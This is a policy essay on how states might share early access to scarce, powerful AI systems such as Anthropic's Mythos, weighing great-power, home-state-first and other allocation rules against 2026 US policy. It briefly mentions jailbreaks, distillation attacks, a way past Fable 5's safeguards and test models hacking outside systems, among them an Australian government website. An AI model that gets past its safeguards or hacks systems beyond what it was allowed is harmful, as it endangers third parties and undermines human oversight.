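# Principles for Distributing Early Access to Scarce, Powerful AI Systems Among States

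## What early access is and why it is scarce

Early access to an AI system means using or testing it before its developer releases it generally, or while a developer or government still restricts its release. Which states should have early access became a practical question in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws largely on its own. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because hackers might misuse it, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage, have been testing it for cyber defence and spying, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). At first, only a few other countries, including the United Kingdom, could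 evaluate it. In early July, the European Commission was still hoping to negotiate access to Mythos and in the meantime had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, as Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported.

Three months matter with a model of this kind. In one government test, Stanciuc reports, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. A government with such a model can look for weaknesses in its own ministries and power grid and start fixing them. It can also look for weaknesses in other people's systems. A government without the model has to find its own vulnerabilities by slower means.

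Mythos is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The United States is its home state, the state that has jurisdiction over the developer and can order it to grant or refuse access. The excluded states are those that wanted the model and had to wait.

### What a state can receive

American officials use the term "trusted partners" for companies or agencies approved to receive a model early. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, objects that the label describes a political standing without specifying what the partner gets. A partner could get at least five kinds of access, which differ greatly.

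The least a developer can share is a report of how the model performed when someone else tested it. A government that reads one may learn that the model can break into a well-defended network, and it can then warn its banks, but it cannot use the model to search its own code for vulnerabilities. Belfield's (2024) sketch of release rules in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* starts with companies sharing the results of their own safety tests and only later adds outside testers who work with the model itself. A developer can stop sending new results, but it cannot take back those a government has already read.

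Pre-release testing gives a government's own specialists access to a model before the public has it. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet public, by the time Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let it test their models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safety guardrails, so testers may briefly have more capability than any paying customer will get. Testers keep what they learn after their access ends, though RUSI cautions against overrating that knowledge, since success on a benchmark is a poor guide to a model's value in a real operation. That caution is fair for most capabilities but less reassuring for finding security flaws, because a spy agency can use a flaw it finds during an evaluation as readily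 as one found any other way.

Ordinary use runs through the developer's servers, either in an application or through a programming interface (API) that lets the customer's own software send requests. With this access, a state can build the model into daily work and scan its systems as often as its allowance permits. Because the model stays on the developer's machines, the developer or its home state can cap or close the account. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, and the company said it could comply only by cutting off all users, as PBS reported. The government has since lifted that order, but the Commerce Department can suspend access again.

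A state might also hold reserved computing capacity, meaning chips set aside so that its requests run even when other customers have to queue. The amount of capacity matters because searching a large body of code takes many runs. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that models do better on mathematics and general reasoning with more computing power at the time of use. Depending on the contract, the state could use the same chips to adapt an existing model or train its own. Chips that a state has bought and installed at home are much harder to get back than capacity it rents in the cloud, which the provider can easily adjust or withdraw. Dennis and colleagues count this flexibility among the attractions of renting out capacity for the provider.

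The last form of access is possession of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer. According to an analysis in Just Security, an adversary with the weights could deploy the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. The holder still needs chips to run the model, a considerable expense if the model is large. But the developer can't cut off access by closing an account, and copying the weights costs next to nothing. Each new holder also gives thieves another place to steal them from. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal syndicates and its own disloyal insiders. A ministry that received the weights would need better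 security than AI companies had at that time.

Unless a partner has the model's weights, the developer or its home state can cut off access. A home state that is unsure of a partner will prefer to offer forms of access it can revoke. The partner takes a risk if it plans its defences around a service that another government can end overnight, and RUSI expects the June order to push states towards models of their own for this reason.

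### Too little capacity, or a closed door

A government that cannot get early access to a model may face one of two obstacles, which are easy to confuse because the government gets the same answer in either case.

One reason early access is scarce is a shortage of computing power. Every request occupies chips for some time, so one user's work can slow or displace another's. In late April 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, when about 50 organisations already had it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials including David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and that new supply deals would take time to help. They feared that more users would limit the government's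 own access. But an Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

It is hard to tell who was right. The officials were judging a company's capacity from outside, and a company that wants more customers has a strong incentive to say it can serve them. There is better evidence for the general shortage. Dennis and colleagues describe a chip supply chain with several points that a single company controls, and a world in which the United States and China have far more computing resources than other countries. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of that chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each nuclear good under export control. A shortage with these causes could end, but it will not end quickly.

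The other obstacle is deliberate restriction. Anthropic could have sold Mythos to anyone willing to pay, up to the limit of its servers, but chose not to. In *Locked Down*, Leicht lists the objections a security official can raise to each way of sharing a model. If the weights are openly published, users can train the guardrails out of them. A competitor can use an open API to train its own model on the answers, which is called a distillation attack. Some paying customer will find a jailbreak, a way of talking the model past its restrictions. And if the model runs in a foreign data centre with poor security, somebody may steal it. Leicht thinks these objections are fair, and more chips would not resolve any of them.

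Limited capacity and deliberate restriction call for different justifications. When capacity runs short, somebody goes without under any rule, so whoever decides has to justify why some requests run before others. An excluded state's complaint is about how it was ranked against the states ahead of it. A deliberate restriction is harder to defend, because the servers could handle the excluded state's requests without displacing anyone else's. The decider has to show that this recipient would misuse the model or let it leak, that refusal would prevent this, and that no lighter measure, such as a capped account or monitored use, would work as well.

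The capacity and security arguments for limiting access therefore fail in different circumstances. If a state pays for its own chips, the capacity argument no longer applies to it, but the security argument still does. A state whose security is as good as that of the states already admitted may still have to wait for capacity, even though the security argument no longer excludes it.

RUSI proposes judging restrictions by established information security rules, including least privilege (nobody gets more access than the task requires), time limits and proportionality. Its example is Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order calls for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the American government up to 30 days with a powerful model before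 other trusted partners receive it. RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum a security review needs or simply the period that could be negotiated. The directive of 12 June does worse by the same rules, because it covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and so did not distinguish an ally's cyber agency from an adversary's.

Officials often cite computing power and security together as reasons for limiting access. The White House did so in April, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An applicant given both reasons doesn't know whether to supply chips or improve its security.

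### Worth more when others lack it

Economists call a good positional when its value to the holder depends on how much of it other people have. Early access to a model like Mythos is positional in only some uses.

The value of early access is most clearly positional in espionage. A flaw in a foreign ministry's software is useful to an intruder until the ministry finds it, and if the ministry gets the same model on the same day, the flaw loses much of that usefulness. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* noted that American intelligence agencies already had early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the June directive shut foreigners out. For such purposes, the head start is what matters, meaning the time between one state's access to a capability and another's. Early access can also give companies an edge. Dennis and colleagues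 expect companies to hold back their most capable systems where exclusive access gives them a competitive advantage, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a place on the American list of trusted partners as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Some of that appeal is prestige, and RUSI warns that people may come to prize pre-release access as a mark of exclusivity, regardless of its practical value.

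Defence works differently, because states run much of the same software. If an American agency uses the model to find a flaw in a widely used operating system and the vendor issues a patch, a hospital in Kenya can install the patch and become safer without access to the model, and American hospitals are no less safe as a result. Executive Order 14409 partly provides for this by directing the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and get patches distributed.

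This protects an excluded state only if the finder reports the flaw and the state installs the patch promptly. An agency that both defends and spies may prefer to keep a useful flaw secret. The state's home-grown software, such as a tax system that its own ministry wrote, gets no benefit because nobody abroad is scanning it. The order names no foreign government among those it means to help, so any protection other countries get comes from happening to use the same software.

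A state that reports such a discovery protects everyone who uses the program, while a state that keeps it secret gains an advantage over the rest. This matters for any sharing scheme, because a state that wants early access for defence loses little when others get it too, but a state that wants it to stay ahead loses its lead. Many peaceful uses also lose little from sharing. For example, a clinic's diagnoses are no worse when a clinic across the border has the same model.

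### Who decides, and on what grounds

At first, developers chose who got early access to a model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, sharing it with selected partners first, and Anthropic picked the first users of Mythos through its Project Glasswing programme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the American government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The terms were unclear because the administration still had not published its framework in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists among those questions whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

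A group of states could decide together who gets early access. Leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, have discussed "trusted partner" access to American models, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Belfield goes further, proposing that the United States and its allies build frontier models jointly. He also proposes an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would promote access and benefit sharing (spreading the gains from AI across countries) and check that states observe safeguards. Who decides also limits which rules for distributing access can be chosen. A company, for example, answers to its owners and its home government, and neither is likely to ask it to rank the world's states by need.

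Whoever decides needs a stated allocation rule that sets which states get access, how much and in what order. There are five main candidates. One gives priority to the great powers or, in its most definite version, to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Another starts with the developer's home state and works outwards through its allies, which is roughly how Mythos has spread. A third rewards contribution, putting states that supply money, chips, energy or safety research ahead of those that supply nothing. A fourth puts the neediest states first, whether they are poor or have weak cyber defences. The last gives every state an equal share, or a share in proportion to its population. Rules that assign shares, whether by head or by contribution, suit scarce computing capacity better than permission to hold a dangerous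 model, which can hardly be divided.

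## Great powers first: permanent Security Council seats as a claim to access

Nobody appears to have worked out a scheme that would give states early access to AI because they hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A case for one would have to draw on related ideas. Some writers argue that a country far ahead in AI may have to share its systems with powerful rivals to avoid a war, and some treaty drafts reserve places for the five permanent members on a body that would govern AI.

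The nearest draft is *Article III* of a treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member executive council, in which the permanent members have five seats and regions share ten elected ones. The agency would restrict AI development, so nobody would receive a model from it. The five would also have less power there than at the UN, because they would lose the veto that makes a permanent seat so valuable. Most decisions need a simple majority and a meeting needs ten members present, so the ten elected members could meet and vote even if all five stayed away. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, had a similar structure. Its governing body would have had eleven states, including the five permanent members, according to *An International AI Development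 Authority in Geneva?*, a blog post that advocates an AI body along the same lines. Bernard Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

### What the Charter and the nuclear treaty gave the five

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of all its members. Article 23 nevertheless gives five of them permanent seats on the Security Council, while the General Assembly elects the other ten Council members for two-year terms. Under Article 27, each Council member has one vote, and procedural decisions need any nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes that include those of all five permanent members, although by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto. One permanent member can therefore defeat a non-procedural resolution that the other fourteen members support.

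Every state that joined the UN accepted this arrangement, so a defender of great-power access can cite it as a case where formally equal states agreed to give a few of them special power. But that power is a vote on matters of peace and security, and these articles do not entitle a permanent member to another country's technology.

Article IX of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify also hold the permanent Security Council seats, but one status does not follow from the other. Delegates signed the UN Charter in June 1945, about three weeks before the first nuclear test. When the NPT opened for signature, the government in Beijing had nuclear weapons, but China's permanent seat was held by the government in Taiwan, which kept it until 1971.

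In return for giving up nuclear weapons, the other parties got two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that can help to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and all five still have their weapons. A similar bargain for AI would let the five hold the most dangerous models. Other states would agree not to train or steal such models in exchange for safe uses of AI and a promise of talks about wider access.

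A permanent-seat rule differs from the NPT, however, because it would require states with frontier models to share them with the other permanent members. The NPT recognised weapons that the five nuclear-weapon states already had, and Article I forbids them to transfer those weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", including one another. An AI rule that followed the NPT would recognise the states whose developers had produced frontier models by some date and forbid those states to pass the models on. Today those states would be the United States and probably China. France, Russia and the United Kingdom would be among the states that get only the peaceful uses.

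Belfield's "NPT for AI" borrows from the nuclear treaty in a different way. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Any state could meet that condition by changing its laws, and no permanent member would be exempt.

### The case for the five

The argument for great-power access begins with the fear of falling permanently behind. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into one that no rival can close. A state that expects to be left behind has a reason to act while it still can, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any bid for unilateral dominance. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced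 AI, considers how other countries might respond to a leader that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. They could obtain the model weights by threatening war or threatening to withhold parts that chipmakers need. A defender of great-power access can argue that if the leader would have to share under threat anyway, it should offer access before anyone makes the threat. The permanent members' fears are the most dangerous to ignore because these states have the five largest nuclear arsenals.

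The defender can add that any allocation rule needs penalties, and that serious international penalties come from the Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that under the nuclear arrangement, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report a violator to the Council but cannot punish anyone, while the Council can impose sanctions or use force. A permanent member has little reason to vote for sanctions on a country that steals one of the best models unless it has access to them itself and so shares the other holders' interest in keeping their number small. The nuclear record offers some support for this, since all five permanent members voted for sanctions on both North Korea and Iran in 2006.

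Speed also counts in favour of the five. Governments could argue for years about which countries are great powers, but they might have only weeks to deal with a dangerous model. The five are already on a list that every UN member has signed. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design for AI chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules, a similarly small group of major states must all approve each rule change, because adding more approvers makes agreement slower. The five also have some practice in talking to one another. Since 2021, an initiative convened by the Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy has brought together non-government experts from the five countries to discuss nuclear risk. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), they discussed AI in nuclear command systems in December 2023 and met online about it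 the following June.

The last argument is that leaks become more likely with every new holder of the weights, so five recipients are safer than 193. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists this risk among the drawbacks of developing AGI jointly, since having more actors could make information security harder.

### Would access reassure a rival?

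Of the five permanent members, only China and Russia need reassuring, since the United States is home to the models in question and Britain and France are its allies. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, and a state without them can still use hackers to carry out sabotage. If the ability to do harm earns access, North Korea has a better claim than most UN members. Rewarding threats with access would also give other states a reason to make them.

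It is also unclear whether giving a frightened rival access is the right way to calm it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an alternative in which the United States keeps its lead and tries to show that it would not use that lead to threaten another country's survival. The paper identifies two reasons a rival might not believe this. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today could look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. And the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds once they have overwhelming power. An aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one, and make large sacrifices to look sincere, because it too wants to avoid being attacked before it gains that power.

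Patell and Guest think restraint could work if rivals are unsure whether such dominance is possible, or whether the United States will achieve it or would want to abuse it. Rivals are surely unsure of these things now, which weakens the argument that only access would work. Writers also disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Hendrycks and his co-authors are near the high end of the range that Patell and Guest describe.

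A defender can argue that the weakness of promises is a reason to share, because a rival that has the model itself doesn't need to trust anybody's word. I find this the best argument for sharing, but whether it holds depends on what the rival gets.

An account on an American server would not reassure a rival, because the American government can close it and the rival cannot easily check that it is getting the developer's best model. The rival would not have to rely on trust if it held the weights, or if the model ran privately on the rival's own special chips, as Aarne and Petrie describe. Under that arrangement, the leader could not withdraw the model, and the recipient could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the hardware might take several more years to develop. Until it exists, giving a rival the weights would reassure it most but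 would also do the most damage if they leaked, so two of the defender's arguments conflict.

Even a copy of the weights would do much less for Russia than for China. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). Russia shares the remaining 5% with Britain, Japan, India and every other country. The United States could therefore run many times more copies of the same model than Russia could, and Russia would still have reason to worry about falling behind.

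Sharing might work better as part of a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two competitors in a technology race that creates risks for everyone. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the pact than by breaking it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. China might fall within that range. Russia has so little computing capacity that it may have no frontier programme worth bargaining over.

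The leading state would probably prefer to offer a smaller concession than access. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a balance of power guarantee, which stops any major state from getting too far ahead, from a sovereignty guarantee, under which the leader keeps its lead but promises not to threaten other states, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They expect leaders to want a sovereignty guarantee and laggards to press for a balance of power guarantee while they still have leverage. A laggard that settles for a sovereignty guarantee could be too weak to renegotiate when an unforeseen technology appears. China and Russia therefore have good reason to ask for access early, even though that is when the United States has the least incentive to grant it.

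### Votes, short lists and leaks

A permanent member that is given access still has its veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) counts the veto among the weaknesses of the nuclear regime because states that hold it can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. Russia voted for the North Korean sanctions of 2006, but in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. Russia's relations with North Korea had changed by then, although the membership of the nuclear club had not. A government that shares a model to win a vote should expect the recipient's support to last only as long as the recipient finds it useful to give.

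Much of the enforcement would not need the Council. A developer can close the account of a state that breaks the rules, and a government can stop chip exports to it. The Council matters when a state has stolen the weights or trained its own model, because there is then no account to close. Even in those cases, UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The United States opposed a global regulator at the Council's meeting in September 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

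States have fought for decades over who should hold permanent seats, so the claim that using the five-member list avoids a fight over membership is hard to accept. India, Japan, Germany and Brazil campaign together for permanent seats, and the African Union wants two for Africa, with the veto. If a seat also brought early access to frontier models, these states would have more reason to seek one, and the five permanent members would have more reason to protect their position.

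Governments could also use other short lists. Forethought proposes nine founding members for its AGI project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Only two of the nine are permanent members. The G7 leaders who discussed "trusted partner" access in June 2026 represented three of the five permanent members. One purpose of that access was to help them build cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. A permanent-seat rule would give China the same tools.

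The leak argument generally favours short lists, but the risk also depends on which states are on them. Suppose each of *n* recipients has the same independent chance *p* of losing the weights to a thief. The chance that at least one of them loses the weights is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 5%, the chance of a leak is 23% with five recipients and 54% with fifteen. But if one of the five has a 50% chance of losing the weights and the other four stay at 5%, the chance of a leak is 59%, higher than with fifteen careful recipients. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation also leaves out the more obvious problem that a home state worried about Chinese or Russian spies would be giving the model to the governments that employ them.

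### Who the five leave out

The permanent seats reflect the settlement of 1945, and they matched power only loosely even then, since France had just emerged from occupation. They match AI capacity poorly today. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* describes the United States and China as the two dominant players in AI development, so Britain, France and Russia would need other grounds for early access. Different measures of present power also produce different lists of states.

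| Measure | Who qualifies | Permanent members left out |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance in AI development | United States, China | France, Russia, United Kingdom |
| More than 10% of AI computing capacity | United States, China | France, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Essential foreign suppliers to the American chip industry | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Taiwan | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom |
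| Nuclear weapons | The five, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | None |
| Five largest populations | India, China, United States, Indonesia, Pakistan | France, Russia, United Kingdom |

India has more people than any other country, and it has nuclear weapons, having refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have classed it as a non-nuclear state. The only reasons to admit Britain or France ahead of India seem to be their alliance with the United States and their permanent seats. Japan and Germany have no nuclear weapons, but they supply things that American chipmakers need, so by stopping exports they could hurt an American AI programme more than Russia could. Brazil would gain little if access depended on present power instead of permanent seats, because its claim rests mainly on its size and on Latin America's lack of a permanent seat, neither of which helps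 it build models or make chips.

Africa has 54 UN members, about 1.5 billion people and no permanent seat. Under a permanent-seat rule, no African government would receive a model early, however much its hospitals or power grids needed one. Most rules based on present power would have the same result. Aarne and Petrie recognise that smaller states may have little reason to cooperate with an agreement that a few powerful ones control, and suggest that the smaller states could act together as a single approver. Similarly, a regional bloc could receive one shared allowance of access, although its members would still have to agree on how to divide it.

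Russia is the hardest recipient to justify. The reassurance argument applies to Russia as fully as to China, because Russia could do enormous harm with its nuclear arsenal and intelligence services. But a model that finds software flaws would help those services break into systems in Ukraine and in the European countries that support Ukraine, including Britain and France, which are also permanent members. Russia might also reject the conditions attached to access. At a Council debate in December 2024, it warned against imposing Western-led rules on AI, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

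A home state could offer Russia less, sharing only test results and patches for widely used software. That would do little to reassure a government afraid of losing its nuclear deterrent. Talks among the five permanent members about AI and nuclear command address that fear more directly, without requiring anyone to hand over a frontier model.

### Can an old list still hold?

A defender can concede that the five seats no longer match the distribution of power and still prefer them to a list based on current strength. For such a list, governments would have to agree on what to measure, then measure it again as countries rose and fell. States near the threshold would have a reason to build more data centres, or more weapons, to get over it. Basing the list on a past date removes that incentive. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but did not become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, because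 Article IX limits that status to states that had manufactured and exploded one before 1 January 1967.

Old lists have also survived large changes. Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991 without a Charter amendment. The Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, but all the new seats were elected. The NPT has lasted more than half a century, even though North Korea withdrew in 2003 and four nuclear-armed states are now outside it.

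This reply answers the complaint that a list must be up to date to last, but it gives less support to great-power access, because those lists have lasted for reasons that would not apply to AI access. The permanent members can veto any amendment to the Charter, so nobody can remove them without their consent. The nuclear-weapon states had their own bombs and would have kept them without the treaty. France, Russia and Britain would have access to an American model only as long as the United States kept supplying it, and a new president could cut them off without their consent, unless they already had the weights.

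An expiry date would make an old list easier for the excluded states to accept. Forethought proposes interim terms for its project, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The NPT originally required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. When they extended it indefinitely in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make a later extension conditional on disarmament. States left off an access list would have reason to insist that it lapse automatically unless they agreed to renew it.

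## The developer's home state first, then its allies

Most leading frontier developers are American, and in 2026 the American government usually put its own agencies first, American companies it had approved next, and friendly states after them. It has never published that order in full. The closest published equivalent is an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, which openly ranked countries.

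### A ranking on paper

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, divided the world into three tiers. Companies in the United States and 18 partner countries, among them Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other states under American arms embargoes could buy none. Each remaining country fell into a middle tier and could import roughly 50,000 leading chips through 2027. A middle-tier government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls, and a company that met American security standards could apply for a larger allowance of its own.

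The rule also controlled model weights. A developer needed a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, unless the recipient was a company based in a top-tier country. The rule did not restrict ordinary use through the developer's servers, so a bank in Poland, a middle-tier country, could have kept using the best American models even if Polish data centres had reached the national cap on chips.

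In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It complained, among other things, that the tiers had demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-class status. The department formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Under the rule, a foreign government could look up its tier, its cap and the steps for raising that cap, which none could do with the access decisions of 2026.

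### Why the home state claims first place

American officials mostly defend their priority on security grounds. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) quotes one telling the New York Post in June 2026 that the restrictions on Anthropic's models were "America making sure the technology is protected". A spy service that wants to steal an American model will probably attack American targets, and if a partner abroad lets the model leak, American banks and agencies will be among the obvious victims. A government that carries this much risk can reasonably ask to decide how much to accept.

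Other countries also bear some of the risk. Advanced models have hacked into outside systems during testing, and the Indian newspaper Mint reported that an Australian government website was among the targets. Australia had no say in how the developers ran those tests.

The home state also has legal authority that nobody else has. The Commerce Department can use export-control law against an American developer, and that law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that the same principle can cover foreign employees who use a restricted model only through an internal tool that sends it requests. This authority gives Washington the power to decide, so no allocation rule will work for American models if Washington rejects it,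 but it does not give Americans a better claim to the models than anyone else.

The duty to one's own citizens is a stronger argument. If a model can find the flaws in a hospital's software, other people will sooner or later have a model that can do the same. A government that shares the first model before the hospital has fixed them puts its own patients at risk for the benefit of foreigners. A senior official made roughly this case to Politico in September. According to Mint's account, the White House wants to review new models and secure American systems before American partners receive the models.

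That reasoning justifies delaying an ally's access while the repairs are made, but not refusing it permanently. The delay needs a deadline, because each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, and a government that waits until its systems are secure could wait indefinitely.

Allies come next, on this view, because they have shown that they can keep secrets. The United States has shared intercepted communications with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for decades through the Five Eyes arrangement. If it trusts the British government with those, it can probably trust that government with a monitored account on an American server. But an intelligence agency's record is much weaker evidence that an allied bank or power company can be trusted, and those are the organisations that most need to scan their own systems.

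Allies can also help the home state. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, may notice a danger that American testers missed, and the flaws it finds in widely used software also affect American networks. The home state loses some of this help whenever it makes the institute wait for access.

### April and May: the company chooses, and the White House objects

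In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos, and Britain was one of the few foreign countries able to evaluate the model. At the end of the month, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access.

The objection seems, at most, to have delayed the expansion. By mid-June about 200 organisations had access, including the American government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* (2026) reported that they included health, communications, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries, which could use the model to scan their own systems.

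Access did not simply track a country's closeness to Washington. In May, Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied Mythos to European Union regulators, while three Japanese banks had reportedly received it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the American government was involved in the banks' access. OpenAI said it would give the EU its latest model, so a government refused by one company could, at that point, still get a frontier model from another.

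### June: an order of precedence, then a ban

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets out part of the sequence for early access to AI models in the United States. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the government first gets access for up to 30 days, and the developer then releases the model to trusted partners that it has selected together with the government. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities may also get access. By its own terms, the order does not create any compulsory licence.

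Three days later Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The executive order doesn't provide for access by allied governments, but it doesn't forbid developers to share with them.

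In the following days Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards against hacking. It reserved Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners. On 12 June it received the directive barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable's safeguards. It called the problem narrow, but complied by shutting off both models for everyone. National Law Review describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

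Within days, Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies at the G7 summit in Evian, France. The official who spoke to the New York Post called an exemption for any country "completely illogical", since the purpose was to keep the technology from foreigners. Leaders and diplomats at the summit were nevertheless talking with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a plan to admit "trusted partners" abroad, which could be countries or companies. The White House said only in a statement that the president's team had an open line to its allies.

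The administration then relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter allowing it to release Mythos 5 to some trusted partners (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The partners were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, ending the ban after 18 days. Foreign users had waited at least four days longer than the approved American institutions.

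### July to October: officials pick the recipients

In July, control over the list of recipients seems to have moved from the companies to the White House. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order called for. CNBC's source said Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models.

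A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that any testing is voluntary, and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This accurately describes the June order as written, but it is less convincing as an account of the summer, when the same administration barred foreigners from two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Levi and colleagues also point out that a developer that declines to take part could be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts.

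The administration finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AISI until American testers had finished with them. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

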